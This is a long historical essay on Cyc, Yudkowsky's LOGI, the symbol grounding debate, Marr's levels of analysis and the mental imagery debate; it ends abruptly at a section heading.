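The evidence of what Cyc could do was mixed. When an engineer mentioned anthrax, it prompted him to choose between the heavy metal band, the bacterium and the disease. Cycorp said that in a Pentagon test in July 1998, Cyc had outscored a dozen other systems combined. Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist, tried Cyc and was impressed by how well it detected inconsistencies between databases, but it got stuck on "Can people run?" and "How big is the Earth?" He concluded that the program had no way to find particular facts in its own store. Lenat nevertheless told Hiltzik that Cyc had goals and an awareness of itself. He also said that Cyc had been told that killing is worse than lying, unlike HAL, the computer that kills its crew in the film *2001*.

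### Yudkowsky's case

Yudkowsky doubted that anyone had told Cyc anything. In 1998 he wrote that Cyc had failed all its major goals and that common sense "obviously can't be implemented as a semantic net". He gave his reasons later, chiefly in LOGI.

In LOGI, Yudkowsky began with the fact that a program runs just as well if every LISP token in its semantic network gets a random new name, such as G0025. He claimed that nobody could then deduce whether G0025 had meant "hamburger" or "chair". If he was right, the program never contained any knowledge of hamburgers, and English-speaking readers supplied it when they saw the word. Cyc's rules and microtheories made it richer than an ordinary semantic network, but its basic terms were still bare names, so the renaming test applies to it too.

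Lenat had seen the same weakness in expert systems, programs that apply an expert's rules to a narrow field. A medical program might have a rule that a patient who reports a symptom has it. The rule fails when the patient lies, but the program cannot anticipate this because, Lenat said in his talk, it only pushes tokens around. His remedy was to add more connections between the tokens. If the program is also told that asking a question is a form of communication, and that communication works only when the speaker wants the hearer to know the truth, it can list the ways the rule might fail by denying each condition in turn. Lenat thought that enough connections would give the tokens meaning. Yudkowsky disagreed, because he thought Lenat was only connecting empty tokens to other empty tokens.

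Yudkowsky then used arithmetic to try to show what the tokens lacked. He imagined researchers who don't know how a computer adds and build an "expert system" for arithmetic by storing facts, such as that twenty-one plus sixteen is thirty-seven. If each number has 32 binary digits, or bits, each has 2^32 possible values, so the full table needs 2^64 entries, or about eighteen billion billion. A processor doesn't need this table because it works on the bits inside the numbers. In each column it adds two bits and a carry, which makes only eight possible cases, and it repeats this for 32 columns.

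The imaginary researchers would run into a "common-sense problem" for addition and start internet projects to collect sums. Futurists would assure them that they only needed faster computers. Yudkowsky thought the researchers had gone wrong by trying to build a high-level process without the level beneath it, which he considered the most damaging mistake in the history of AI. He thought that in people the level beneath concepts is the machinery of the senses. Someone who pictures a journey from A through B to C does not need a stored rule to see that it went from A to C.

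He admitted that the analogy was partly unfair, since it could not prove that AI's real troubles had the same cause. The analogy also assumes that a compact process can generate the facts of common sense, as it can for addition. That is plausible for space and movement, where a picture can replace many rules. It is less plausible for the number of tyres on a car or the name of the president, which nobody can work out from a picture of anything else. Lenat was betting that a large share of common sense consists of facts like these.

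In July 2001, after Hiltzik's article reached the Extropians list, Yudkowsky allowed that some of Cyc's symbols might have content. He thought Cyc might understand words such as "before", "after" and "cause", because those concepts largely concern how things connect, and Cyc had connections. But it could not understand "the ball is red", even if it parsed the sentence perfectly, because it had no visual system, no concept of redness abstracted from experience and no image of a typical ball.

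LOGI adds two objections to any content that programmers write by hand. The first, opacity, is that an AI's own processes may be unable to modify content that they could not have produced. A programmer might write a routine that recognizes butterflies and attach it to a token called "butterfly". The AI could run the routine but could not adapt it to a new problem or combine it with "blue" to imagine a blue butterfly. The second, isolation, is that an AI given a ready-made concept lacks whatever it would have had to learn to form the concept itself, along with the related concepts it would have learned in the process. Yudkowsky accepted that programmers might need to write a few concepts to get an AI started, but he wanted the AI to replace them with its own as early as possible.

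Isolation describes Cyc better than opacity does, because every assertion in Cyc was an object that other assertions could refer to. The program could therefore reason about its own contents to some extent. Opacity in Yudkowsky's sense does not depend on whether people can read the system. Cyc's store was about as readable to people as any large AI system has ever been, but its basic terms had no internal structure for the program to work on.

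### Harnad, Hofstadter and an older joke

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem. LOGI borrows his comparison of a semantic network to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where each definition leads only to more Chinese. Harnad proposed that the most basic symbols should name categories that the senses can pick out, and that other symbols should be combinations of these. For example, "zebra" would combine "horse" and "stripes".

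Yudkowsky shared the diagnosis but thought the term "grounding" was misleading, because it suggests that a designer starts with symbols and then attaches them to the world. He preferred to ask what symbols are made of, a question he credited to Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). LOGI argues that a program without the right "symbolstuff" contains no symbols at all. Yudkowsky took his statement of the problem from Harnad, but his design tries to answer Hofstadter's question. Hofstadter's own objection to Cyc, as Hiltzik reported it, was somewhat different: he thought that intelligence lay in choosing among partly good options with imperfect knowledge, and was not founded on vast numbers of facts.

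A third source of the renaming test is *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), in which the computer scientist Drew McDermott made fun of programmers who call a procedure "UNDERSTAND" and then believe that it understands. He advised them to call it "G0034" and see whether anyone was still convinced. In April 2001 Yudkowsky listed the essay among the works he had read at about fifteen. He turned what McDermott meant as a discipline for programmers into a claim about what a network can represent, which is much harder to defend.

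### Can the links identify the tokens?

But the structure of a big network may reveal what its tokens stand for. During an online argument about Cyc in 2008, one participant compared the problem to codebreaking. A very short coded message could mean almost anything, but beyond a certain length, which cryptographers call the unicity distance, only one reading makes sense. "The G1757 is in relation G1758 to the G1759" might mean that the cat is on the mat or that the dog is under the sofa. If other assertions describe the shape of G1757's pupils, and still others define pupils as parts of eyes and eyes as things that respond to light, then G1757 can't be the dog.

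This reply seems right within limits, and LOGI partly concedes it. Yudkowsky wrote there that a Martian could look at the arithmetic expert system and work out that it was about addition. He did not prove that the Martian could work out nothing from a million assertions about hamburgers, chairs and people. But the codebreaker finds the answer by comparing the network with what she already knows about cats and eyes. Cyc had only the network, and so had nothing to compare it with. The reply therefore refutes the claim that nobody could tell "hamburger" from "chair", but leaves open whether the program could.

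### Hanson's objection

Hanson made a more practical complaint in 1998, when he told Yudkowsky that it was odd to praise Eurisko but ignore the lesson that Lenat, its author, drew from it. Lenat had concluded that researchers had found most of the big ideas and now had to collect a great many small pieces of knowledge. "Lenat's wrong," Yudkowsky replied. He thought Lenat had succeeded with a large insight and then failed with small ones.

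Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2008, after Yudkowsky wrote that Lenat had been "wasting his life on Cyc". Hanson answered that Lenat had a plausible theory and that Yudkowsky should rebut it. He argued that if AIs learn slowly because they know so little, then architecture matters less than people think and somebody has to enter the knowledge. He admitted that many of Cyc's particular choices were open to criticism, but said that no other collection came near it in size and scope. Yudkowsky replied that a trainer could teach a chimpanzee to hold up signs reading "Paris", "Is-Capital-Of" and "France" in the right order, but could not explain to it that Paris is the capital of France, even though a chimpanzee's mind is far more sophisticated than Cyc. Hanson said that computers already did plenty of things that chimpanzees can't.

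In the exchange, Hanson predicted that AIs able to use Cyc's tidy assertions would arrive well before AIs able to use ordinary human writing. He also expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge if knowledge mattered as much as Lenat believed. Neither happened. Language models learned from enormous amounts of ordinary writing, and Cyc's assertions played no significant part in their success. Lenat and Hanson were right that an AI needs to absorb a huge amount of knowledge, but wrong that people would have to enter it by hand.

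### Fehlinger's objection

In April 2001 Jim Fehlinger turned the argument against Yudkowsky's own design, which Yudkowsky had just summarized as a stack of code, senses, concepts and thoughts. Fehlinger found the stack too static and "dangerously perched on the edge" of the fallacy that Yudkowsky had named after LISP tokens with suggestive names.

Yudkowsky protested that the design had four layers of behaviour above the code, none of which merely copied the layer below. That may answer the charge that the design was static, but it does little to answer the objection to the names. "Concept" and "sensory modality" were suggestive labels on components that nobody had built, and a reader who replaced them with G0025 and G0026 would have had only a diagram to go on. The design did say what each part should do, and Yudkowsky's milestones of the same year required working parts, but Fehlinger's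 suspicion was reasonable until someone built them.

### How Cyc ended up

The philosopher Copeland, in *CYC*, called the project the severest test so far of the physical symbol system hypothesis, the idea that manipulating symbols is enough for intelligent action. With about $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work, Cyc had enough money and time to be a serious test. It grew to about 30 million assertions but never took over its own education, which Lenat had scheduled for 1994. OpenCyc shut down, and Cycorp survived by selling data integration and information retrieval systems much like those of larger software firms.

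In the summer of 2023, weeks before Lenat died, he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*. They argued that language models were fluent but unreliable, and that Cyc could lay out each step of its reasoning for people to check. Lenat had once offered Cyc as a complete route to general intelligence, but he and Marcus now proposed joining it with a language model. Cyc would check the model's output, and the model would suggest new assertions for Cyc.

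Later writers praised Lenat more than his method. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, credited him with being the first person to try really hard to make symbolic AI work. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, called Cyc a magnificent experiment that, if nothing else, demonstrated the need for frameworks beyond logic alone, though he said he had never managed to use it. Yudkowsky had predicted that Cyc would fail, but so had others, and the failure doesn't confirm his explanation. Cyc might have failed because its tokens were empty, because entering facts by hand was too slow, or because its engine could not find the right facts among millions, as Pratt thought.

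### Language models and the grounding premise

Language models make it possible to separate these explanations, because they lack senses, as Cyc does, but people don't enter their knowledge by hand. A model trained only on text receives words and pieces of words as arbitrary numbers. If an engineer shuffled the numbers consistently before training, the model would learn just as well. Everything it learns about hamburgers comes from how "hamburger" occurs among other words, so by the logic of the renaming test it should contain no knowledge.

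In 1995 Lenat used a pair of sentences to show why machines needed Cyc. In one, the police arrested the demonstrators because "they" feared violence, and in the other because "they" advocated it. He wrote that statistics about words could not settle who "they" were. Language models learn from such statistics, and they now routinely resolve cases like this. Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2024), in *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer*, treat this as support for the distributional hypothesis, the old idea in linguistics that a word's meaning shows in the words used around it. They argue that patterns of use are enough for reasonably human-like language.

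Yudkowsky was wrong here too. *Artificial Addition* (Yudkowsky, 2007) retold the arithmetic story with a longer list of what he saw as ways to avoid the real problem. These included building a machine that would learn sums by exploring the Web, and training neural networks without understanding how they did arithmetic. Together, these two approaches describe fairly well how language models came about. A 2023 LessWrong post, *The world where LLMs are possible*, praised the essay but admitted that it had "aged not so well".

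Part of his case still holds. Training gives each word an internal pattern of thousands of numbers, which interacts with the patterns of the words around it. He said LISP tokens lacked this sort of inner structure. The model learns it along with all the related concepts, as his complaint about isolation implies it should. But language models count against his claim that this structure has to come from sensory experience. LOGI held that without such experience there was "no raw material to work with", and in 2001 he wrote that learning new concepts required the ability to reconstruct sensations. Text turned out to be raw material too, but people with eyes and hands wrote it, so it carries traces of what they saw and touched. A defender of grounding can fairly say that the models borrow their grounding from us.

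In *It's a (Blind) Match!* (2025), Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers tried to match one model's representations of images with another's representations of words, using only the distances within each set and no examples of a picture paired with its name. This worked for many small sets of categories. The experiment is close to a renaming test with real data, and it suggests that the pattern of relations among words can identify what they refer to, provided there is something other than words, such as images, to compare it with.

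In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*, Xu and colleagues compared people's ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings by language models. The models came close to people on qualities such as how pleasant or emotionally arousing a word is. They did worse on qualities tied to the senses, and worst on those tied to moving the body. Models also trained on images did better on the visual qualities. Yudkowsky's post about Cyc had similarly separated words like "before" and "cause" from words like "red". He expected words in the second group to be nearly empty of meaning, but in language models their meaning is only less complete.

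## Marr's account of vision and the idea of levels

Yudkowsky thought that concepts depend on the sensory systems, and he took much of his account of these systems from David Marr, a British neuroscientist who worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and died in 1980, aged 35. Marr's book *Vision* (1982) contains two ideas that readers easily confuse: a general view of what it takes to explain any system that handles information, and a theory of how people see. Yudkowsky borrowed from the theory of seeing. The general view was more useful to someone who hoped to build a mind without copying a brain, but there is little evidence that he or Goertzel took it from Marr.

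### Explaining a cash register

Marr held that a full explanation of such a system has three levels, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register.

Marr began with what the cash register does and why. It adds prices instead of multiplying them because of what shoppers expect. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which goods reach the cashier, or on whether they are split into two piles and paid for separately. Buying something and returning it for a refund should cost nothing overall. Marr pointed out that these conditions together define addition, so they determine what the register must compute, however it is built. He called this part of the explanation the computational theory.

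The next level covers how the register adds. The register needs a way of writing numbers and a procedure, or algorithm, for adding them in that notation. Most registers use decimal digits, add them from the right and carry when a column exceeds nine. The choice of notation matters because it makes some facts easier to see than others. Decimal makes it easy to recognize powers of ten but hard to recognize powers of two, and binary does the reverse.

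The last level is the physical device. A child adding on paper may follow the same procedure as the transistors in a cash register. Marr also mentioned a machine built from Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set, that plays tic-tac-toe and cannot lose.

Marr described the levels as "coupled, but only loosely". A procedure has to suit both the task and the machine, but there is usually a wide choice at each level. He did not always list three levels. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) listed four, and his *Representing Visual Information* listed two. The idea grew out of work on the housefly by Werner Reichardt and Tomaso Poggio, who distinguished the fly's circuits, its algorithms and its behaviour. In *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised* (2012), Poggio recalls that Marr insisted on replacing the level of behaviour with one of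 computation.

Marr cared most about the computational theory because he thought others had neglected it. He wrote that trying to understand perception by studying only neurons was like trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers. He thought AI researchers made a related mistake when they treated a program that performed a task as a theory of the task. Ritchie and Hanna made a similar complaint about AM in 1984.

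### From an image to a shape

In Marr's theory, vision starts with an array of light intensities at the eye. These intensities depend on the shapes of the surfaces in view, how much light the surfaces reflect, the lighting, and the viewer's position. Marr thought that the main job of vision is to recover shape from the intensities and that the brain cannot do this in one step, so he proposed three stages.

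Suppose someone looks down into a bucket. The first stage, the primal sketch, records where the brightness changes and groups the changes into edges, bars and blobs. For the bucket, it would contain two rough circles, one inside the other. The 2½-D sketch adds which way each visible patch of surface faces and roughly how far away it is. The circles become a rim near the viewer and a base further off, with walls sloping between them. The sketch is called 2½-D because it depends on the viewpoint and leaves out the far side of everything. The final stage, the 3-D model, describes the bucket in terms of its own axis and volume, so the description stays the same when the viewer moves.

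Marr owed part of this theory to a lecture that the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington gave in October 1973. Her patients with damage to the right parietal lobe could recognize a bucket from the side, but when they saw one from above they vehemently denied that it was a bucket. Patients with damage on the left often could not name an object or say what it was for, but they could show that they had grasped its shape, even from an odd angle. Marr concluded that the brain stores an object's shape separately from its use, and that vision alone can work out the shape.

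Many programmers then believed that vision generally needs knowledge about the things being seen. One program identified a black blob in a picture of an office as a telephone by using the knowledge that desks have telephones and that telephones are black. Marr agreed that such knowledge sometimes helps, and recalled that he had correctly identified a brown blob among his lettuces as a rabbit, but he denied that vision generally needs it.

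### The stages become "2.5D code"

Yudkowsky took up Marr's stages in the 1998 version of *Coding a Transhuman AI*. A passage that survives in his post of 2 June 1999 describes a series of steps between the pixels and the 3-D model, each extracting higher-level features than the last, "using a lot of computer code". He called all of these layers Marr's "2 1/2-D" world, although Marr used the term for a single stage.

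When a reader asked for more about Marr's model, Yudkowsky replied that Marr deserved credit for "pre-inventing the concept of domdules", but that AI needed "2.5D code" instead of 2.5D vision. A domdule, or domain module, was his early name for a part of the mind with built-in machinery for one kind of subject matter. Vision as Marr described it fits this definition well, because it extracts shape without help from general knowledge. Yudkowsky wanted a module that would do the same for computer programs, which he considered the natural environment of an AI.

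A year later, Yudkowsky (2000) explained in *What is a codic cortex?* that the analogy between a "codic cortex" and the visual cortex was meant to be exact. People see that a knife has an edge before they think about what the edge is for. In the same way, an AI would notice that a piece of code follows a pointer without first checking that the pointer leads anywhere, and only afterwards consider whether that was a mistake.

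But the analogy fails at an important point, because Marr needed his stages to explain how the brain recovers the dimension that an image loses, whereas a program loses nothing on its way into a computer. In LOGI, Yudkowsky recommended giving an early AI accurate data about a simple virtual world, with nothing to reconstruct. He reasoned that if programmers degraded the data and then wrote code to restore it, the two efforts would cancel out. He therefore kept Marr's layers without their original purpose, which left the general idea of building complex features out of simple ones. Marr made that idea famous, but it does not depend on his particular stages.

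LOGI cites Marr for this idea and for the "2 1/2D world". Its design includes his stages, but its accounts of code, the senses, concepts and thoughts do not use his three levels of analysis and at most resemble them.

The resemblance is strongest where Yudkowsky retells the psychologist Roger Shepard's explanation of why people have three kinds of colour receptor. The colours of natural surfaces vary along five to seven dimensions, so three kinds are too few to tell all surfaces apart. But natural light varies along only three dimensions, according to 622 measurements in different weather and at different times of day. Three kinds are therefore just enough to correct for the lighting, so that a fruit looks the same colour at noon and at sunset. This is a computational theory in Marr's sense, because it explains what colour vision achieves and why three kinds of receptor suffice. Yudkowsky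 credits Shepard and does not connect the explanation with Marr.

### LOGI's five levels of organization

Yudkowsky used the word "levels" for something else, and he introduced it with an example from biology. Molecules make up cells, cells make up tissues, and tissues make up organs. LOGI divides the mind into five such layers. One of its examples is a game in which an AI must discover which objects open a lock. The answer is the red ones, and the game can illustrate every layer:

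| Level | What it consists of | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Functions and data structures | Routines that store the position and colour of each object |
| Sensory modalities | Systems that detect features in data | Detectors that report the colour of a whole object |
| Concepts | Patterns learned from experience and stored for reuse | "Red", formed when the AI notices that the objects that worked have similar colours |
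| Thoughts | Temporary structures built from concepts | "The red object will open the lock" |
| Deliberation | Sequences of thoughts that pursue a goal | Predicting which object will work, trying it, and looking for an explanation if it fails |

Programmers would write the code and the sensory modalities, and the AI would learn its concepts and invent its thoughts as needed. Yudkowsky did not expect the upper layers to appear by themselves once the lower ones were in place. He also warned that a project would need the right five layers, not just any five, to succeed.

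Marr's three levels, computational theory, algorithm and hardware, are explanations of the same event, such as a cash register adding two prices. LOGI's levels are parts within larger parts, so the concept "red" is a component of the thought about a red object, much as a cell is a component of a tissue. Each level of LOGI would therefore need all three of Marr's explanations. For "red", these would cover why it helps to group objects by colour, how the AI finds the group, and what hardware it uses to do so.

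Yudkowsky's scheme is closest to Marr's in his story about researchers who tried to store every sum. Yudkowsky blamed a missing level of organization. Marr could have said that the researchers knew what to compute but lacked a good notation and algorithm. Both men used thirty-seven as an example, though nothing suggests that Yudkowsky got it from Marr.

### Building a mind without copying a brain

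Yudkowsky and Goertzel both assumed that a machine could think without imitating the brain in detail. Neither set out the case as a formal argument, but it needs three premises:

1. It is possible to describe what a mind does without describing its hardware.
2. Researchers can find that description.
3. Once they have it, engineers can build a mind on other hardware.

Yudkowsky relied on this reasoning when he criticized the founders of AI for ignoring the senses. He thought they should have worked out what the senses contribute to intelligence and then, if possible, found something simpler to do the same job. Goertzel's version comes from his psynet model, which identifies a mind with certain large-scale patterns of activity. Any machinery will do if these patterns emerge from it. *Webmind's Digital Environment*, a chapter from an unpublished book by Ben Goertzel and his father Ted, states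 that in principle the model could run on a brain, a supercomputer or a network of PCs.

#### Does the hardware matter?

The cash register example supports the first premise for simple devices. One objection is that the levels constrain one another much more than Marr's word "loosely" suggests. Poggio wrote in 2012 that it was time to emphasize the connections between the levels again, as he and Reichardt had done before Marr joined the discussion.

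Both designers supplied evidence for this objection. Neurons can fire about 200 times a second, so Yudkowsky reasoned that whatever the brain does in under a second must take fewer than 200 steps in sequence, with vast numbers of neurons working at once. The brain might find a relevant memory by comparing the present scene with every stored memory simultaneously. An ordinary computer of 2002 could take about two billion steps a second but do very little in parallel, so an AI's programmer might have to redesign memory altogether, perhaps by storing similar memories in the same place. Yudkowsky accepted that the resulting AI might miss associations that people find obvious and have to compensate with longer chains of reasoning, so the change of hardware would affect how the AI thought as well as how it ran.

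Goertzel had considered biological computers and tried two supercomputers before he settled on networks of PCs, which were cheaper and easier to program. He wrote that on other hardware Webmind would have been similar in the abstract but "different in almost every detail". He also doubted that AI based on logical rules would have become important if parallel computers had dominated the market. If he was right, the available machines even influenced which theories researchers found plausible.

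These are constraints on how a machine performs a task, and a defender can reply that the task itself stays the same. Marr gave a similar answer to people who thought the brain's parallel design set it apart from computers, noting that anything programmed in parallel can also run one step at a time. But it may then run far more slowly, and speed is often part of the task. A housefly adjusts its flight 21 milliseconds after a visual signal. A program that took an hour to calculate the same adjustment correctly would be useless to a fly. A description of what a mind does must therefore include time limits, which not all hardware can meet. The premise still holds in this weaker form, which allows for machines very unlike brains.

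#### Can anyone find the description?

The second premise is harder to defend. Four short conditions are enough to define what a shop wants from a cash register, but nobody has a comparable list for thinking. Goertzel's definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve complex goals in a complex environment, is far too broad to determine what a designer should build. Yudkowsky did not expect a short definition, because he thought intelligence depended on many specialized parts.

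Designers can also easily mistake what a part is for. Yudkowsky gave the example of a brain region that researchers usually associate with recognizing faces. Studies of brain damage suggested that this region also helps people learn other very fine visual distinctions, so a designer who left it out of an AI that had no need to recognize faces might deprive the AI of a more general ability.

Marr himself needed evidence about brains to find out what vision was for. Warrington's patients persuaded him that vision could provide an object's shape without knowledge of its use, which programmers had not guessed from thinking about the task. Shepard relied mainly on measurements of daylight to explain colour vision, but he was trying to explain a fact about the eye that scientists already knew. Researchers seeking functional explanations often start from a known mechanism and ask what it achieves.

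Marr's experience also shows that researchers can make progress without knowing the whole mechanism. He and Poggio proposed an algorithm for judging depth from the differences between the two eyes' images. When experiments on human vision showed that the brain did not use it, they replaced the algorithm but kept their computational theory. The cognitive scientist Shimon Edelman argues that a complete explanation must cover every level, but that a project needs a clear hypothesis about function to guide it from the start. On this view, researchers can begin with a rough idea of what a mind does and correct it as they learn about the brain.

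Yudkowsky also replied that copying the brain would not avoid the problem. Neuroscience was incomplete, so anyone who imitated human vision without knowing what the senses contribute to thought might leave out something essential and never notice. This is a good argument against a partial copy. It does not apply to a complete copy, which would include the parts nobody understood, but nobody in 2002 could make one.

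#### Is the description enough?

Marr's own example counts against the third premise. He considered Noam Chomsky's theory of grammar a true computational theory because it specified the correct structure of an English sentence without specifying how anyone works it out. Terry Winograd, an AI researcher, complained that the theory could not run on a computer. Marr thought Winograd had misunderstood what the theory was for, but he agreed that somebody still had to do the separate job of finding an algorithm.

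LOGI leaves much of this job undone. For example, Yudkowsky specified that the stored pattern for a concept must recognize instances of the concept, be able to alter an imagined scene to fit it, and have enough internal structure to combine with other concepts. The AI must also be able to learn the pattern with a realistic amount of computing. He admitted that meeting all these requirements at once was the fundamental difficulty. The requirements would help a designer test a proposed algorithm, but they do not supply one.

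The defence is that engineers need only one algorithm that works, and it doesn't have to be the brain's. Marr had stressed that many algorithms can usually perform the same task. But the fact that this is true of addition is weak evidence that it is true of thought, and even if many algorithms for a task are possible, people may not know how to find any of them.

### Learning as another level

Poggio's 2012 paper suggested a way around the second and third premises. He found it surprising that Marr's book left out how an animal learns to see. Machine learning had shown that if researchers know how a system can learn to recognize objects, they can build one without knowing which algorithms it ends up using. He therefore added learning as a level above computation, and evolution as a level above learning. If researchers knew how to evolve a good learner, they would not need to understand the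 learner either.

Two colleagues objected, and Poggio printed their remarks at the end. Keith Nishihara, who had worked with Marr, thought that learning was another subject for the three levels to explain, with its own computational theory, algorithms and mechanisms. Joel Leibo asked whether evolution was just one more learning algorithm, and did not see how anyone could describe a complex system completely at the level of learning. They seem to be right about how to classify learning, since engineers who train a system still choose a goal for it and an algorithm that adjusts it towards that goal. Poggio's practical point still holds, because the goal can be much simpler than a description of everything the trained system will do.

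In the same paper he called deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, probably "just a distraction". He quoted Marr's complaint that neural network theories did not explain what functions they were meant to perform or why. Later that year, however, a deep network won the main image recognition contest by a wide margin.

Poggio gave a reason why layers of features should help. He estimated that a single object can produce at least 10^8 distinguishable images as its position, angle and apparent size change, whereas people can distinguish perhaps a thousand types of dog at most, so the hard part of recognition is coping with changes of view. If early layers cancel out those changes, a system might learn to recognize a face from one example instead of about a hundred million. This supports the part of Marr's theory that Yudkowsky borrowed. But Yudkowsky had expected programmers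 to write the layers by hand, whereas training produces them in the systems that came to dominate computer vision. LOGI names the sensory modalities among the best candidates for direct coding.

The success of trained networks confirms that a machine can do much of what a mind does without copying the brain in detail. It gives less support to the designers' plan to first work out what each part of a mind should do and then build it.

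Marr's three levels remain in use. *Blueprints of the Mind*, a teaching site at the University of Basel, recommends a 2024 article in which Máté Lengyel defends them as a framework for neuroscience and extends them to newer work. The levels also show what is odd about a trained network. Engineers who train one to add know what it computes, because they chose the task, and they can print out every number inside it. But nobody chose its algorithm, so they may not know whether it carries digits like a cash register or does something else. In an interview with the podcast Brain Inspired, Poggio compared the present state of AI to the decades between Volta's invention of the battery and Maxwell's equations, when people could use electricity but did not yet have a theory of it.

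## Mental imagery and the artificial senses

Marr explained how the visual system gets from an image to a description of the objects in it. Yudkowsky also needed a way to get from a description to an image. In LOGI, an AI thinks by building scenes inside its senses and examining them, so a sense that could only take in data would not be enough. He drew on research into mental imagery, the experience of seeing something in the mind's eye. By 2002 psychologists had been arguing for about thirty years over what such images are.

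### The imagery debate

Stephen Kosslyn, a psychologist at Harvard, held that mental images have a spatial layout, as pictures do, so that the bow and stern of an imagined boat are further apart than the bow and the anchor. He also thought that people form these images in the visual system. Zenon Pylyshyn, a Canadian cognitive scientist, held that the experience of imagery rests on a description in a language-like format. He thought that people who seem to inspect an image are working out what they would see if the object were there, using what he called tacit knowledge of objects and of seeing, which they can use without being able to state it.

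Who is right matters in practice to a designer of AI. If images have a layout of their own, a thinker can read facts off them that nobody stored. But if they contain only what the thinker already knew, a machine with imagery would still need someone to supply the knowledge.

Much of the early evidence in the debate came from reaction times. In *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, Shepard and Metzler (1971) showed eight people 1,600 pairs of line drawings each. Every drawing showed ten cubes joined into an arm with three right-angled bends. Half the pairs showed the same shape at different angles. The other half showed a shape and its mirror image, so people could not find the answer by spotting a distinctive part. They pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different".

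When the two shapes were the same and in the same orientation, people took about one second. The time rose in a straight line with the angle between them, to between four and six seconds at 180 degrees, as if people were turning the object in their heads at about 60 degrees per second. Turning it in depth, which changes the whole drawing, took no longer than turning the drawing on the page. All eight people said they had imagined rotating one object to match the other. Shepard concluded that some thinking is entirely spatial, but other researchers disputed this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In 1979 Pylyshyn found that the apparent speed of rotation depended on how hard the comparison was, which would be unexpected if people were simply turning a picture.

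In Kosslyn's best-known experiment, reported in *Visual Images Preserve Metric Spatial Information* (Kosslyn, Reiser and Ball, 1978), eleven students memorized a map of a fictional island with seven landmarks, including a hut, a well and a lake. The 21 distances between landmarks were all different. Each student pictured the map, focused on one landmark and heard the name of another. The student then imagined a black speck flying straight to the second landmark and pressed a button when it arrived. The times rose with distance, with a correlation of 0.97.

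The students might have been searching a mental list in which distant landmarks had more entries between them. To test this, the team asked another group only to say, as fast as possible, whether the second landmark was on the map. Searching a list should still have taken longer for distant landmarks, but the correlation between distance and response time fell to 0.09. In a separate experiment with letters on a line, greater distances took longer even when no other letter lay in between.

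These controls are evidence against a list, but they do not rule out tacit knowledge. People told to imagine a flying speck are being told to simulate a flight, and everyone knows that longer flights take longer. The fast group had no flight to simulate. A third group gives Kosslyn's side a better answer. The team told these people to zoom in on the first landmark until it filled the image, and to be sure to "see" the second before answering. The instructions did not mention scanning, yet the correlation was still 0.89. Pylyshyn replied in 1981 with an experiment in which people imagined a light going off at one place on a map and another coming on elsewhere, and distance made no difference. Borst and Kosslyn (2008) compared scanning of mental images with scanning of visible objects and found that the speeds were highly correlated. Tacit knowledge would have to be very accurate to produce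 that match.

### Aftereffects and brain scans

Aftereffects, the distortions that follow long exposure to a pattern, offer a way round this stalemate because most people do not know which direction the distortion takes. LOGI cites a 1977 experiment by Ronald Finke and Marty Schmidt as evidence that imagery can produce weak afterimages. The experiment concerned the McCollough effect, which differs from an ordinary afterimage. After someone looks for several minutes at vertical bars on red alternating with horizontal bars on green, black-and-white vertical bars look faintly green and horizontal ones faintly red. The article *McCollough effect* places the cause early in the visual cortex, probably in its first area, partly because experimenters can produce opposite effects in the two eyes. If imagined bars could also produce the effect, imagery would influence a very early stage of visual processing.

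Finke and Schmidt repeated the experiment with 36 students (*The quantitative measure of pattern representation in images using orientation-specific color aftereffects*, 1978). For ten minutes the students looked at a grid of black squares on a background that switched between red and green. They imagined the squares joining into vertical bars on one colour and horizontal bars on the other. They were then shown 20 black-and-white patterns and picked which half of each looked redder. Guessing would give a score of about 10. The main group of 19 averaged 13.74, and five of them scored 20.

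That group contained only the students who said afterwards that they had not relied on remembering which bars went with which colour. Sixteen others admitted doing so at least some of the time. Leaving them out was reasonable, since that strategy leads to the opposite answer. But the average for all 35 students who answered is about 9.5, slightly below chance, so the result depends on how far one trusts the students' accounts of their own strategies. Not all later attempts succeeded, and a 1993 experiment with imagined checkerboards found no significant aftereffect. Winawer, Huk and Boroditsky (2010) provide better support for Kosslyn. After people had spent a long time imagining movement in one direction, they were more likely to see real test patterns as moving the opposite way, as they would after watching real movement.

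By the 1990s researchers could also look for imagery in the brain. The primary visual cortex, or area 17, is laid out like a map, in which neighbouring points in the field of view activate neighbouring points on the cortex. The centre of the view activates cortex at the very back of the head, and the edges activate cortex further forward. Kosslyn, Alpert and colleagues (1993), in *Visual Mental Imagery Activates Topographically Organized Visual Cortex*, used this layout in a scanning experiment with 16 people. With their eyes closed, they pictured letters either as small as they could still make out or as large as they could without losing the edges. Small letters produced more blood flow about 88 millimetres behind a standard reference point in the brain, and large letters about 69 millimetres behind it, as expected from the map.

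The main analysis left out three people whose response times suggested that they had not followed the instructions. Including them gave a weaker version of the same pattern. Kosslyn and colleagues warned that they could not tell area 17 from neighbouring areas that have their own maps, and in two earlier experiments the active spot had been too far forward for the size of the letters. LOGI cites this study and states without qualification that imagery activates the primary visual cortex.

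Pylyshyn could also reply that a brain area may be active during imagery without contributing to it. In 1999 Kosslyn's group answered this in part by disrupting the area with magnetic pulses, which impaired both imagery and perception. However, some people blinded by damage to the primary visual cortex still report vivid images. In 2021 Alfredo Spagna and colleagues pooled many brain-imaging studies and found that imagery regularly engaged part of the left temporal lobe but not the early visual cortex. Imagery and vision clearly share machinery, but it is much less certain that imagery always reaches the primary visual cortex. Yudkowsky's design requires only that they share machinery. In LOGI he leaves open how far down the visual system imagery goes, but doubts that it reaches the first layers of the eye.

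### The triangular light bulb

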